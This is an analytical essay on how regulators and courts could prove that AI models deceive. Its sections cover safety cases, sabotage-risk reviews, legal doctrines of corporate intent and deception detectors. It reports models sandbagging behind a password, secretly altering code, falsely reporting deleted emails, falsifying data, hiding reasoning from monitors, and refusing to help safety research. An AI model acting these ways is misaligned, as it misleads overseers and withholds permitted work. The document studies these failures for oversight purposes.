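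The classification brings extra duties, such as testing, but does not keep a model off the market. Computing power is a convenient basic fact because developers know early how much they will use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, notes that developers have to allocate computing resources before training starts. Computing power is also a crude measure, since better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. Another passage of the preamble, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, therefore calls for regulators to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

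A large training run is no evidence that a model is inclined to deceive. At most, it suggests that the model may be capable of deceiving well. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to choose which developers must show that their models are safe, but it is weak evidence of whether those models are safe.

### Safeguards against a danger nobody could rule out

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its own model in May 2025. Its safety policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, and also when Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below them. Anthropic had cleared an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not clear Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be able to significantly help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

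Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company adopted, including classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also limited how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as a model. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions.

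This works like a rebuttable presumption, except that Anthropic both wrote the rule and decides whether the presumption has been rebutted. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, points out that the company promised in 2023 to define the next level of protection by the time it reached this one. Its May 2025 policy did not publicly define that level, and a spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the safeguards also had a gap from May 2025 until April 2026.

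### What a safety case argues

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that engineers devised the method for predictable systems built to a specification, and that language models are not such systems.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer might make such an argument about scheming. They divide the risk into three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

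P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(model can scheme) × P(model will scheme | it can) × P(unacceptable outcome | it will scheme)

| Probability | Why it might be low | How that argument could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model can scheme | It lacks the necessary reasoning or awareness of its situation | It deliberately underperformed in the tests |
| It will scheme, if it can | Tests would have caught it, or its training was unlikely to produce a schemer | It behaves well only when it expects a check |
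| Scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome | It is not capable of such harm, or safeguards would prevent it | It has abilities that the testers missed |

Suppose a developer estimates these probabilities at 5%, 10% and 2%. Multiplied, they give a risk of 0.01%, or one in 10,000. But if the model hid its abilities during testing, the first and third estimates could both be too low. If the true figures were 50% and 20%, the risk would be 1%, a hundred times the estimate. Balesni and colleagues warn that such numbers would very likely be badly calibrated, and offer the formula mainly to organise the argument.

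Only the second probability depends on what the model would try to do. A developer could therefore make a good safety case without settling the model's intent, by showing that it cannot scheme or could do little damage if it did. Some safety work also plans for models that turn out to be deceptive. Balesni and colleagues thought alignment research was too immature to support the main argument, and they listed many assumptions that nobody had yet confidently satisfied. But arguments from inability get weaker as models improve, so developers may increasingly have to rely on evidence about what their models are inclined to do.

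### Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk

Anthropic's policy commits it to making an "affirmative case" about misalignment for future models that cross a further capability threshold. It practised making such a case on Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal team and METR both endorsed this conclusion, though they questioned some of the evidence and arguments. The report came out in October 2025, five months after Opus 4, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

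A report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. METR again agreed overall, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also graded the four main claims behind that conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's grade for the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
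| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

The second claim is reassuring only if the third is true, because an assessment that found nothing would mean much less if Opus 4.6 could hide its goals.

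METR had two major objections. It thought Anthropic relied too heavily on artificial tests without analysing how the model's awareness of being tested affected the results, and it pointed to continuing misbehaviour such as cheating. It also found little evidence of the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do unsupervised. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably.

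Private information from Anthropic both raised and lowered METR's confidence. One of Anthropic's experiments measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the reported score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

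METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is sensible to consider, but nobody could have had it before release. A regulator could get some of it by first allowing release to a small group of users.

Anthropic's next assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), was published in August and covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. It also listed ways it might be wrong, such as its models having stronger covert abilities than it believed.

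Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

Later reviewers should have more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that this would not be enough, because METR is understaffed, it has close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection matters most here, because reviewers who can criticise a release but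 cannot stop it do not do the job of a licensing authority, however much they can see.

### A search for sabotage that found none

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 directly for sabotage. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another AI model simulated the users and the results of the assistant's actions.

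In one kind of task, the assistant had to help make a model less inclined to preserve itself. It could sabotage the work, for example by producing poor training data. The investigators varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether it was changing itself or another model. If the assistant sabotaged only the research that would change itself, that would suggest it was protecting itself.

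An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of those runs, and every one they reviewed was a false alarm, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for doing less than the best possible job. Souly and colleagues therefore confirmed no sabotage in any of the four models.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 did often refuse to help. They sometimes objected that a model should not be involved in its own training, or that the work needed more human oversight. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to format some text for the study, on the grounds that the research involved deception. Refusals like these can hold up safety research, but they are not deceptive, because the researcher knows the work has not been done.

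Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence about Opus 4.5. They leave open that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught, or in response to a trigger they did not try. They covered a limited set of scenarios and only one kind of sabotage, and they could not read GPT-5's full chain of thought. When asked, the models could also tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, which makes good behaviour in those scenarios harder to interpret.

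Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe cases from other simulations in which frontier models secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These cases do not contradict AISI's finding, but they show why a clean result in one set of scenarios should not clear a model for every kind of work.

### Proving a negative

Supporters of a duty to show safety say that the developer only has to reach a stated level of confidence. Nobody can prove that a model will never deceive anyone, and a rule that required such proof would ban every model. Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent tests without sabotaging any of them. If its true rate of sabotage were one in 1,000, the chance of that result would be only about 5%. The developer could therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000.

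That calculation assumes the model behaves in use as it does in the tests. A model that sabotages work only when it is sure nobody is watching could pass three million tests as easily as 3,000. The developer would therefore need another kind of evidence, such as proof that the model could not recognise a test or could do little harm in its intended job.

The reply also requires someone to state the level, which Anthropic's reports have not clearly done. Bowman and colleagues avoided the term "safety case" for their pilot because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it had reached a predetermined level. METR complained that the Opus 4.6 report gave no rough idea of how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a standard, nothing prevents a developer from tolerating each new failure or a critic from treating any failure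 as disqualifying.

A regulator can also narrow what a developer has to prove. A developer who cannot show that a model is safe for every purpose may still be able to show that it is safe for summarising documents without internet access. The regulator could permit that use and forbid unsupervised work on other AI models until the developer had better evidence.

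## Presumptions about what the developer intended or knew

A regulator can hold back a risky model without blaming anyone, but once a deceptive model has harmed somebody, people will ask what its developer intended and knew. This can be hard to establish, even for courts with long experience of judging companies, because a company's knowledge is spread among its employees and a model may learn to deceive without any of them wanting it to.

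### Three accusations

| Accusation against the developer | Evidence that would support it | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| It meant the model to deceive | Instructions, training examples or rewards that favoured false statements | The examples were for a game or a test |
| It knew the model deceived people and released it anyway | Test results and incident reports that reached the people who approved the release | It believed it had fixed the problem |
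| It misdescribed the model's honesty | A public claim that conflicts with internal results, or has much less behind it than readers would expect | The claim was a sincere opinion with a reasonable basis |

Direct evidence that a developer intended deception is rare. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) describes a case where it existed. A trader named Coscia used a program that placed large orders and cancelled them once they had moved the price, and the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for it to act "like a decoy". A language model can learn to mislead people without anyone giving such an instruction.

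The third accusation concerns the developer's own words, so nobody has to decide what the model was thinking. In *Omnicare*, a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court imagined a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. Even if the belief is sincere, the statement can mislead, because investors would expect the company to have consulted one. A developer that called its model honest could mislead people in a similar way if its only check was to ask the model.

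### Pooling what employees know

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a coding model often claims to have finished work that it hasn't. A salesman who has never seen the results tells customers that the model reports its work accurately. Neither employee has lied, but whether the company has depends on whether a court may combine the tester's knowledge with the salesman's statement.

The leading American decision is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), available on OpenJurist. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash using several cheques, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved this instruction because large companies divide their work and could otherwise plead ignorance of what their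 employees collectively knew.

The prosecution also had to prove that the bank had broken the rules wilfully. Jurors could find that it had if a single employee had acted wilfully or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". There was evidence of both. One head teller knew that the withdrawals had to be reported but once chose not to file a report because the man was "a good customer", and other employees suspected that he was a bookmaker avoiding the rules.

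Pooled knowledge is therefore easier to establish than pooled intent. In *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) find that courts have generally refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty corporate mind. When prosecutors charged the California utility PG&E, they told a grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the company's employees, but at trial the judge required jurors to find that a particular employee had acted wilfully. Nyquist and her co-authors work for a law firm and write from corporate defendants' point of view, but Justice Department officials also said in 2025 that they wanted to avoid cases built on knowledge spread across many employees.

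A court could therefore find that the AI company knew its sales claim was false, but it could not conclude from that alone that the company meant to mislead customers. The case would change if a manager had withheld the results from the sales staff so they could keep making the claim. The manager's intent might then be enough to show the company's intent, and courts are reluctant to protect a company that deliberately keeps knowledge from some of its staff.

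### Choosing not to know

A company may also avoid learning a fact. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a French company's deep fryer from a model sold abroad, which carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that jurors could treat this avoidance as knowledge of the patent.

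The opinion, on FindLaw, holds that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This standard is stricter than recklessness or negligence.

A developer that sees alarming early results and cancels the rest of the test is probably wilfully blind. One that never thought to test for deception is not, though it may be negligent. Bathaee suggests that relying blindly on AI that nobody understands may itself be evidence of wilful blindness. That goes too far if the only evidence is the system's opacity, because its owner may have no reason to suspect deception. A more convincing example in the same article is a trader who sees his program repeatedly placing and cancelling orders and chooses not to investigate.

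Repeated warnings also matter where the law requires only awareness of a danger. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* contrasts two American cases. Jurors acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people, although prosecutors argued that its executives had known about the defect. A California jury convicted a woman of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents. The state's highest court later held that such a murder charge requires awareness that one's conduct endangers life. Similarly, a file of reports about the same kind of deception would be much stronger evidence against a developer than general awareness that models sometimes say false things.

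### Reading intention from a company's systems

Australian judges have inferred a company's intention from the way it organised its business. The High Court of Australia's *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) summarises one such case, which lawyers usually call *Productivity Partners*. A college sold online courses, and the government paid the fees as loans to the students. Once a student had been enrolled for about two weeks, the college could keep the fee and the student owed the debt, even if the student never studied.

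The college paid agents to recruit students, and some agents pressured people or misled them. As safeguards, college staff telephoned applicants without the agent present, and the college withdrew students who did not attend in the first week and could not be contacted. It dropped both safeguards in September 2015. According to the High Court of Australia's full judgment, the college's monthly income from the scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December. Among students who stayed past the deadline, the share who completed no units rose from 81.9% to 98.9%.

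The court held that the college had acted unconscionably. Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that systems are "inherently purposive" and inferred from the removal of the safeguards that the college had intended to profit in this way. Justice James Edelman similarly reasoned that a company can have an intention that no individual employee holds. Both drew on the work of Bant, whose *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) restates her view that companies show their states of mind through their systems, policies and practices. Not everyone accepts that these can prove intent. The Australian Law Journal's *ALJ Vol 100 No 3 Contents* (2026) lists an article by Shane Herbst and Kanaga Dharmananda on the limits of Bant's model.

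A system can reliably produce something nobody wanted, as a factory produces smoke, so its output doesn't always show what its makers intended. Inferring intent was safe in the college's case because its senior staff knew exactly what the two safeguards prevented.

A developer's training process is also a system in this sense. Suppose a developer penalises its model for claiming to have finished work that it hasn't, then drops the penalty because customers prefer cheerful reports. If the developer knew how many false claims the penalty had been preventing, a court could reasonably infer that it accepted more of them in order to please customers. The inference would be much weaker against a developer that had never thought of such a penalty.

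### Failing to prevent fraud

Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. Since the offence took effect on 1 September 2025, British prosecutors have been able to use it without proving that the organisation intended the fraud or that any director knew of it. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable not to have any.

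If a salesman lies about a model's honesty to win a contract, his employer may be guilty unless it can show it had proper training, checks and supervision. If the model tells the lie itself, the offence probably does not apply, because a person must have committed the underlying fraud and a model is not a legal person.

Parliament could create a similar offence of failing to prevent deception by an AI system, with a due diligence defence like Canada's. Deciding which procedures are reasonable would be difficult while tests for deception are still unreliable.

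### When a program makes the contract

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange through a program that one of B2C2's founders had written. After Quoine failed to update some passwords, its exchange stopped receiving outside prices. B2C2's program then sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they resulted from a mistake that B2C2 could not fairly exploit.

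B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set an extreme default price in case market data ran out, but he had not expected other traders to accept it by mistake or planned to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

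The majority's method suits a program whose author chose its rules. With a language model, it may be that nobody chose the behaviour in dispute, so examining what the programmers knew or intended might reveal nothing. Lord Mance's approach is more useful when a developer learns about a deception afterwards, because the developer can still decide whether to keep the benefit, even though it can't undo what the model said.

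### Proposals for black-box models

Bathaee foresaw this problem in 2018 with an imaginary trading program. Its designer tells it only to make a profit and gives it a Twitter account. It learns to repost news, some of it false, before and after its trades, and makes money when a share price crashes. Liability for market manipulation depends on whether the designer intended to distort prices, and he can truthfully say he had no idea what the program was doing.

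Bathaee would make liability depend on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it. If a person supervises a transparent system, the ordinary tests of intent still work. If nobody supervises an opaque one, the people who deployed it bear the risk, and they may be liable simply because it was unreasonable to use it at all. Bathaee rejects a general rule of strict liability, arguing that developers cannot take precautions against harms they can't predict, but acknowledges that the proposal would work much like strict liability in dangerous settings.

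Today's models are also less opaque than the article's strongest kind of black box, which nobody can analyse even afterwards. AISI learned a good deal about Mythos 5 by changing what the model was told and rerunning it. A developer that could have run such experiments but chose not to has a weaker excuse than Bathaee's trader.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using an AI system's characteristics as evidence about the people who made it. They treat the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a measure of care. If a developer rewards a system for getting around copyright protection, the reward is direct evidence of intent to infringe. An instruction to maximise engagement at all costs would suggest recklessness or negligence instead.

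The strongest part of this proposal is its use of records. Reward rules, training data and warnings in a system's own logs often date from before the dispute, like the written plans that executives use to defend their share sales. The proposal is weaker in relying on *Bank of New England* to show that courts can combine employees' knowledge into corporate intent, since courts have mostly not gone that far. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that developers should answer for risks described in their training data, but leave the limits to the courts. This part is weak too, because a large model's training data describes almost every kind of fraud, and its developer could be presumed to have foreseen them all.

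A model's goal-directedness is also better evidence of its own aims than of its developer's. Mythos 5 pursued its task persistently, as Anthropic presumably wanted, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic wanted it to invent supporters.

### Does the chain of intent break?

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, replies that human intention is involved at every stage of an AI system. Somebody chooses what the system should optimise, others train and deploy it, a user gives it a task, and somebody should be watching for harm. Hilbert would trace responsibility through these choices and grade each person's fault, from purpose down to negligence, by how specific their intention was and what they knew or should have known.

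Hilbert illustrates this with dice. Someone who makes a die with only one face knows what it will show, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses the range of results but not any particular throw. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, so its developer may be to blame for making some kinds of result too likely, even without having chosen the words.

This is a good account of responsibility but a less convincing one of intent. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to a chosen end. That fits a developer who picks deception as a way to keep users talking, but not one who picks a harmless goal and later discovers that deception helped the model reach it, because that developer never chose deception as a means. Hilbert is right that the second developer may still be responsible, but usually because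 it should have foreseen the behaviour. Accordingly, Hilbert's main suggestion about proof is a rebuttable presumption that the system was defective, which doesn't concern what anyone wanted.

California has adopted a narrower version of the idea. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, and the law creates no presumption of intent or knowledge.

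In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let product liability claims about the chatbot's design go ahead. She also said she was not yet prepared to treat its output as speech, which the Constitution might have protected. The parties told the court in January 2026 they had agreed to settle, so no jury has decided what the company knew or intended.

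### The company and the engineer

A presumption can be fair to a company but unfair to its employees. The company can decide which tests to run, what records to keep and when to release a model. An engineer may control none of these and may know only one part of the system. A company can be taken to know what its tester and its salesman each know, but the salesman can't be taken to know what the tester knows.

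The Australian judges found the college's intention in its system, but they separately examined what Wills, a senior executive of its parent company, personally knew. He had chaired the meeting where the managers decided on the changes, and he knew what the safeguards were for. He was liable even though he said he had not realised that the conduct was unconscionable.

Justice Edelman used the example of an employer who sends out a truck with badly secured brakes to explain how much knowledge such liability requires. The employer must have believed that driving the truck posed a real risk to the public. Noticing some wire holding the brakes together, or even thinking they were probably defective, is not enough. An engineer who notices an odd result in a test log is like the employer who notices the wire. She is much closer to Wills if she understands that the model is deceiving users, believes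 that this could hurt them and helps to release it anyway.

If courts can't hold the company responsible, blame may fall on the person closest to the accident. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who had been watching a video on her phone. She had been careless, but she had not designed the car. Pursuing companies only when an individual is also guilty could similarly encourage investigators to find an engineer to charge.

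Neither the engineer nor the company should face a mandatory presumption of intent in a criminal trial, for the reasons given in *Sandstrom*. A presumption of knowledge against the company is fairer in a civil case, provided that the basic fact appears in the company's own records and the company can use those records to rebut the presumption.

### Deception that nobody intended

Training can produce deception that no employee wanted. Meta said it had trained CICERO to be largely honest, but the program made promises in Diplomacy that it had already planned to break.

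A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer gives a coding model 1 point whenever a reviewer accepts its work as finished and nothing when it admits failure. Reviewers check one claim in five and deduct 1 point if it is false. When the model cannot finish a task, claiming success earns it on average

(0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 1) = 0.6 points.

Admitting failure scores no points, so training will favour the lie. The developer added the deduction to encourage honesty, but the deduction would have to be more than 4 points for training to favour honesty.

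This developer did not intend to train a model to lie, though it may have been negligent in not doing the calculation. If an employee did the calculation and warned that the model would probably learn to lie, managers who carried on regardless were reckless. Once customers begin reporting false claims, the company knows about them. The same reward can therefore support different accusations as the developer learns more, and the most useful evidence is often what the developer did after it found out. A company that corrects the reward at once probably never wanted the lies, but a company that keeps it because the false reports please customers can no longer call them an accident.

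Nothing that AISI or Anthropic has published suggests that Anthropic wanted Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. It is harder to say whether Anthropic knew of the tendency before releasing the model. Answering that would require knowing Anthropic's earlier test results and what the people who approved the release had read.

The accusation with the most public evidence behind it concerns Anthropic's claim that its models had thought their targets were simulated. Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, that claim could mislead readers even if Anthropic believed it, because they might have expected better evidence than the models' own statements, unless Anthropic had told them what the claim was based on. Anthropic later withdrew the claim and explained why, which is evidence that it had made a mistake rather than tried to mislead anyone.

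## How well current tests detect deception

Anthropic withdrew its explanation because it had relied on what its models said about themselves. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, read its chain of thought and watch how it behaves in tests. Each method detects some deception, but none is yet reliable enough to prove by itself that a model meant to deceive.

### Building and scoring a probe

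Few deception detectors need less computation than a linear probe. In a training example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the model processes a statement about the blue whale twice, first after an instruction to "pretend you are an honest person" and then after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The statement stays the same, so any consistent difference in the model's activations should come from the instruction.

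The probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the activations at a chosen layer of the network. Training adjusts the weights so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. To judge a new reply, researchers average the activations over its text and calculate

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where the h's are the averaged activations and the w's are the weights. They flag the reply if its score exceeds a threshold.

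Papers usually report two results for a probe. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so a perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The second is the share of deceptive replies the probe catches when its threshold is set to flag only a small share of honest ones, often 1%. The second matters more for an accusation, which requires deciding whether a particular reply was deceptive.

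*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that in early tests, probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. But some of those tests used role-play. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can trade on a secret tip and then lie to its boss about it, so it is unclear whether the probe detected deception or acting.

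### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a much broader test. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, describe it as 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, written by four openly available models. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions did little better than guessing on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

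The hardest dataset contains hazardous questions that the model has shown it can answer. When asked whether it knows the answers, the model often says no. On these lies, the benchmark's probe for one Llama model had an AUROC of 0.12, so the probe usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies. Reversing the probe would not help in general, because the reversed version would fail on any lies that the original ranks correctly. Reading the replies doesn't help much either, because the Llama model gave the exact reply "I do not know the answer" 190 times, and 78 of those replies were lies.

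Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect whether a model knew the answer to a question. They took 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and measured the difference in activations. This difference separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The approach is promising because it tests for knowledge, which also matters in law. But when they set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

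*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a similar problem with a Mistral model. A standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.47 across four of the datasets. Separate probes, each trained on part of one dataset and tested on the rest, averaged 0.93. The activations therefore contain useful information, but finding it requires training a probe on labelled examples of the same kind of lie. A regulator investigating a new kind of incident would rarely have such examples.

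Even a high AUROC can be misleading. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested AI agents on office tasks. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted no emails but reported deleting all the eligible ones. A probe for such false reports had an AUROC of 0.979 on Gemini's work.

| False positives allowed per turn | False reports caught, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 |
| 2% | 21 |
| 5% | 37 |

The false-positive rates apply to each turn of a task, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of turns. At the 2% setting, an honest agent that took 20 turns would have about a one-in-three chance of triggering at least one false alarm if the turns were independent. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of Gemini's work. The probe could therefore help an auditor find suspicious reports, but not show what Gemini believed.

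The most encouraging recent result comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026), which studied censored Qwen3 models. These models often state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, they did almost as well as an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated statements had similar accuracy. The models are more realistic test subjects than ones that researchers have trained to lie. But they readily identified their own falsehoods when asked, whereas a strategic deceiver might hide its falsehoods from the investigator.

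### A blind search for underperformance

AISI ran a harder test, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models and trained two to hide their abilities. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many tasks unless its input contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three had no such training, but two had distracting quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, and the third was a small model padded to look larger.

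A second team had 160 working hours to find the two underperformers without knowing how the models were trained. It correctly identified Oak, but called Cedar, the other underperformer, "the only model that should be deployed". It gave each of the remaining models more than a 90% chance of hiding its abilities. Probes correctly signalled deception in one of the two underperformers, but they also reacted to the distracting habits, and the team judged them too unreliable to use.

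The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example restored its full performance, which exposed it. The team also cleared one innocent model but now had too little confidence that Oak was guilty, so it finished with two correct out of five. Later analysis suggested that the same method would have caught Oak if the team had had time to try it on the hacking challenges.

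Training on an example restored the hidden abilities of both guilty models, but it sometimes improved innocent ones too, so it works better as a remedy than as a test of guilt. A developer can use it before measuring a model's abilities, without first proving that the model was hiding anything.

Taylor and colleagues caution that they cannot estimate error rates from one team of investigators and ten models, five of which came from a practice round. They also trained the models directly to underperform, so there was no written plan to discover. Models that develop such behaviour on their own might be easier to catch because they reason about it, or harder because they resist the remedy.

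### What reasoning text can show

A clearly written plan to deceive is good evidence, as Smith and colleagues accept. It is most convincing when the model then carries out the plan and nobody had asked it to write fiction or follow a script.

The absence of a plan to deceive in a model's written reasoning proves much less. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose the hinted answer, often when they would otherwise have chosen another, and then wrote a justification for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the hints were not designed to test deception, but the results show that written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

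A model's written reasoning tends to reflect its real process when the model could not do the task without it, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). When the model does not need the reasoning, it may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. An elaborate fraud is therefore more likely to leave a written trace than a one-word lie such as "fixed". *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason write substantially more faithful reasoning than other models, though that evidence comes from a study that tested only one kind of hint.

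Newer models may leave fewer traces of deception in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how often three models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 complied only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra complied 60.9% of the time. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Learning that a monitor would read its reasoning was sometimes enough to make it write much less.

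OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, and it told the model to evade in most of its evasion tests. Monitors did better when they could see the model's actions. In one sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that read the whole record caught almost all the sabotage. But actions reveal less about deliberate underperformance, because a model that is holding back may look exactly like one that can't do the task.

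Reasoning can also be incomplete without being deliberately deceptive. When Astra got around a rule in some impossible coding tasks, it often described this as ordinary reorganising of the code, whereas Sol more openly called it bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not assume this is deliberate concealment and says it is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. Mythos 5's talk of "personas" may be similar. A monitor that searches for an admission would miss both, and the absence of one would not show that the model had an innocent belief.

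### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested or that its surroundings are simulated. How often it appears depends heavily on the test. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work and found signs of it in 9.6% of Astra's reasoning, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, used artificial scenarios designed to tempt Astra into deception or sabotage. Astra expressed awareness in 41% of those runs at one reasoning setting and in 51% at a higher one.

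These figures include only what the models write down. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's awareness as significant and "not always verbalized", and reports that Sonnet 5 expressed such awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

Apollo's main result was that, in a simulated research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, partly because it often recognised the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to give any alignment assessment of a leading model for the same reason.

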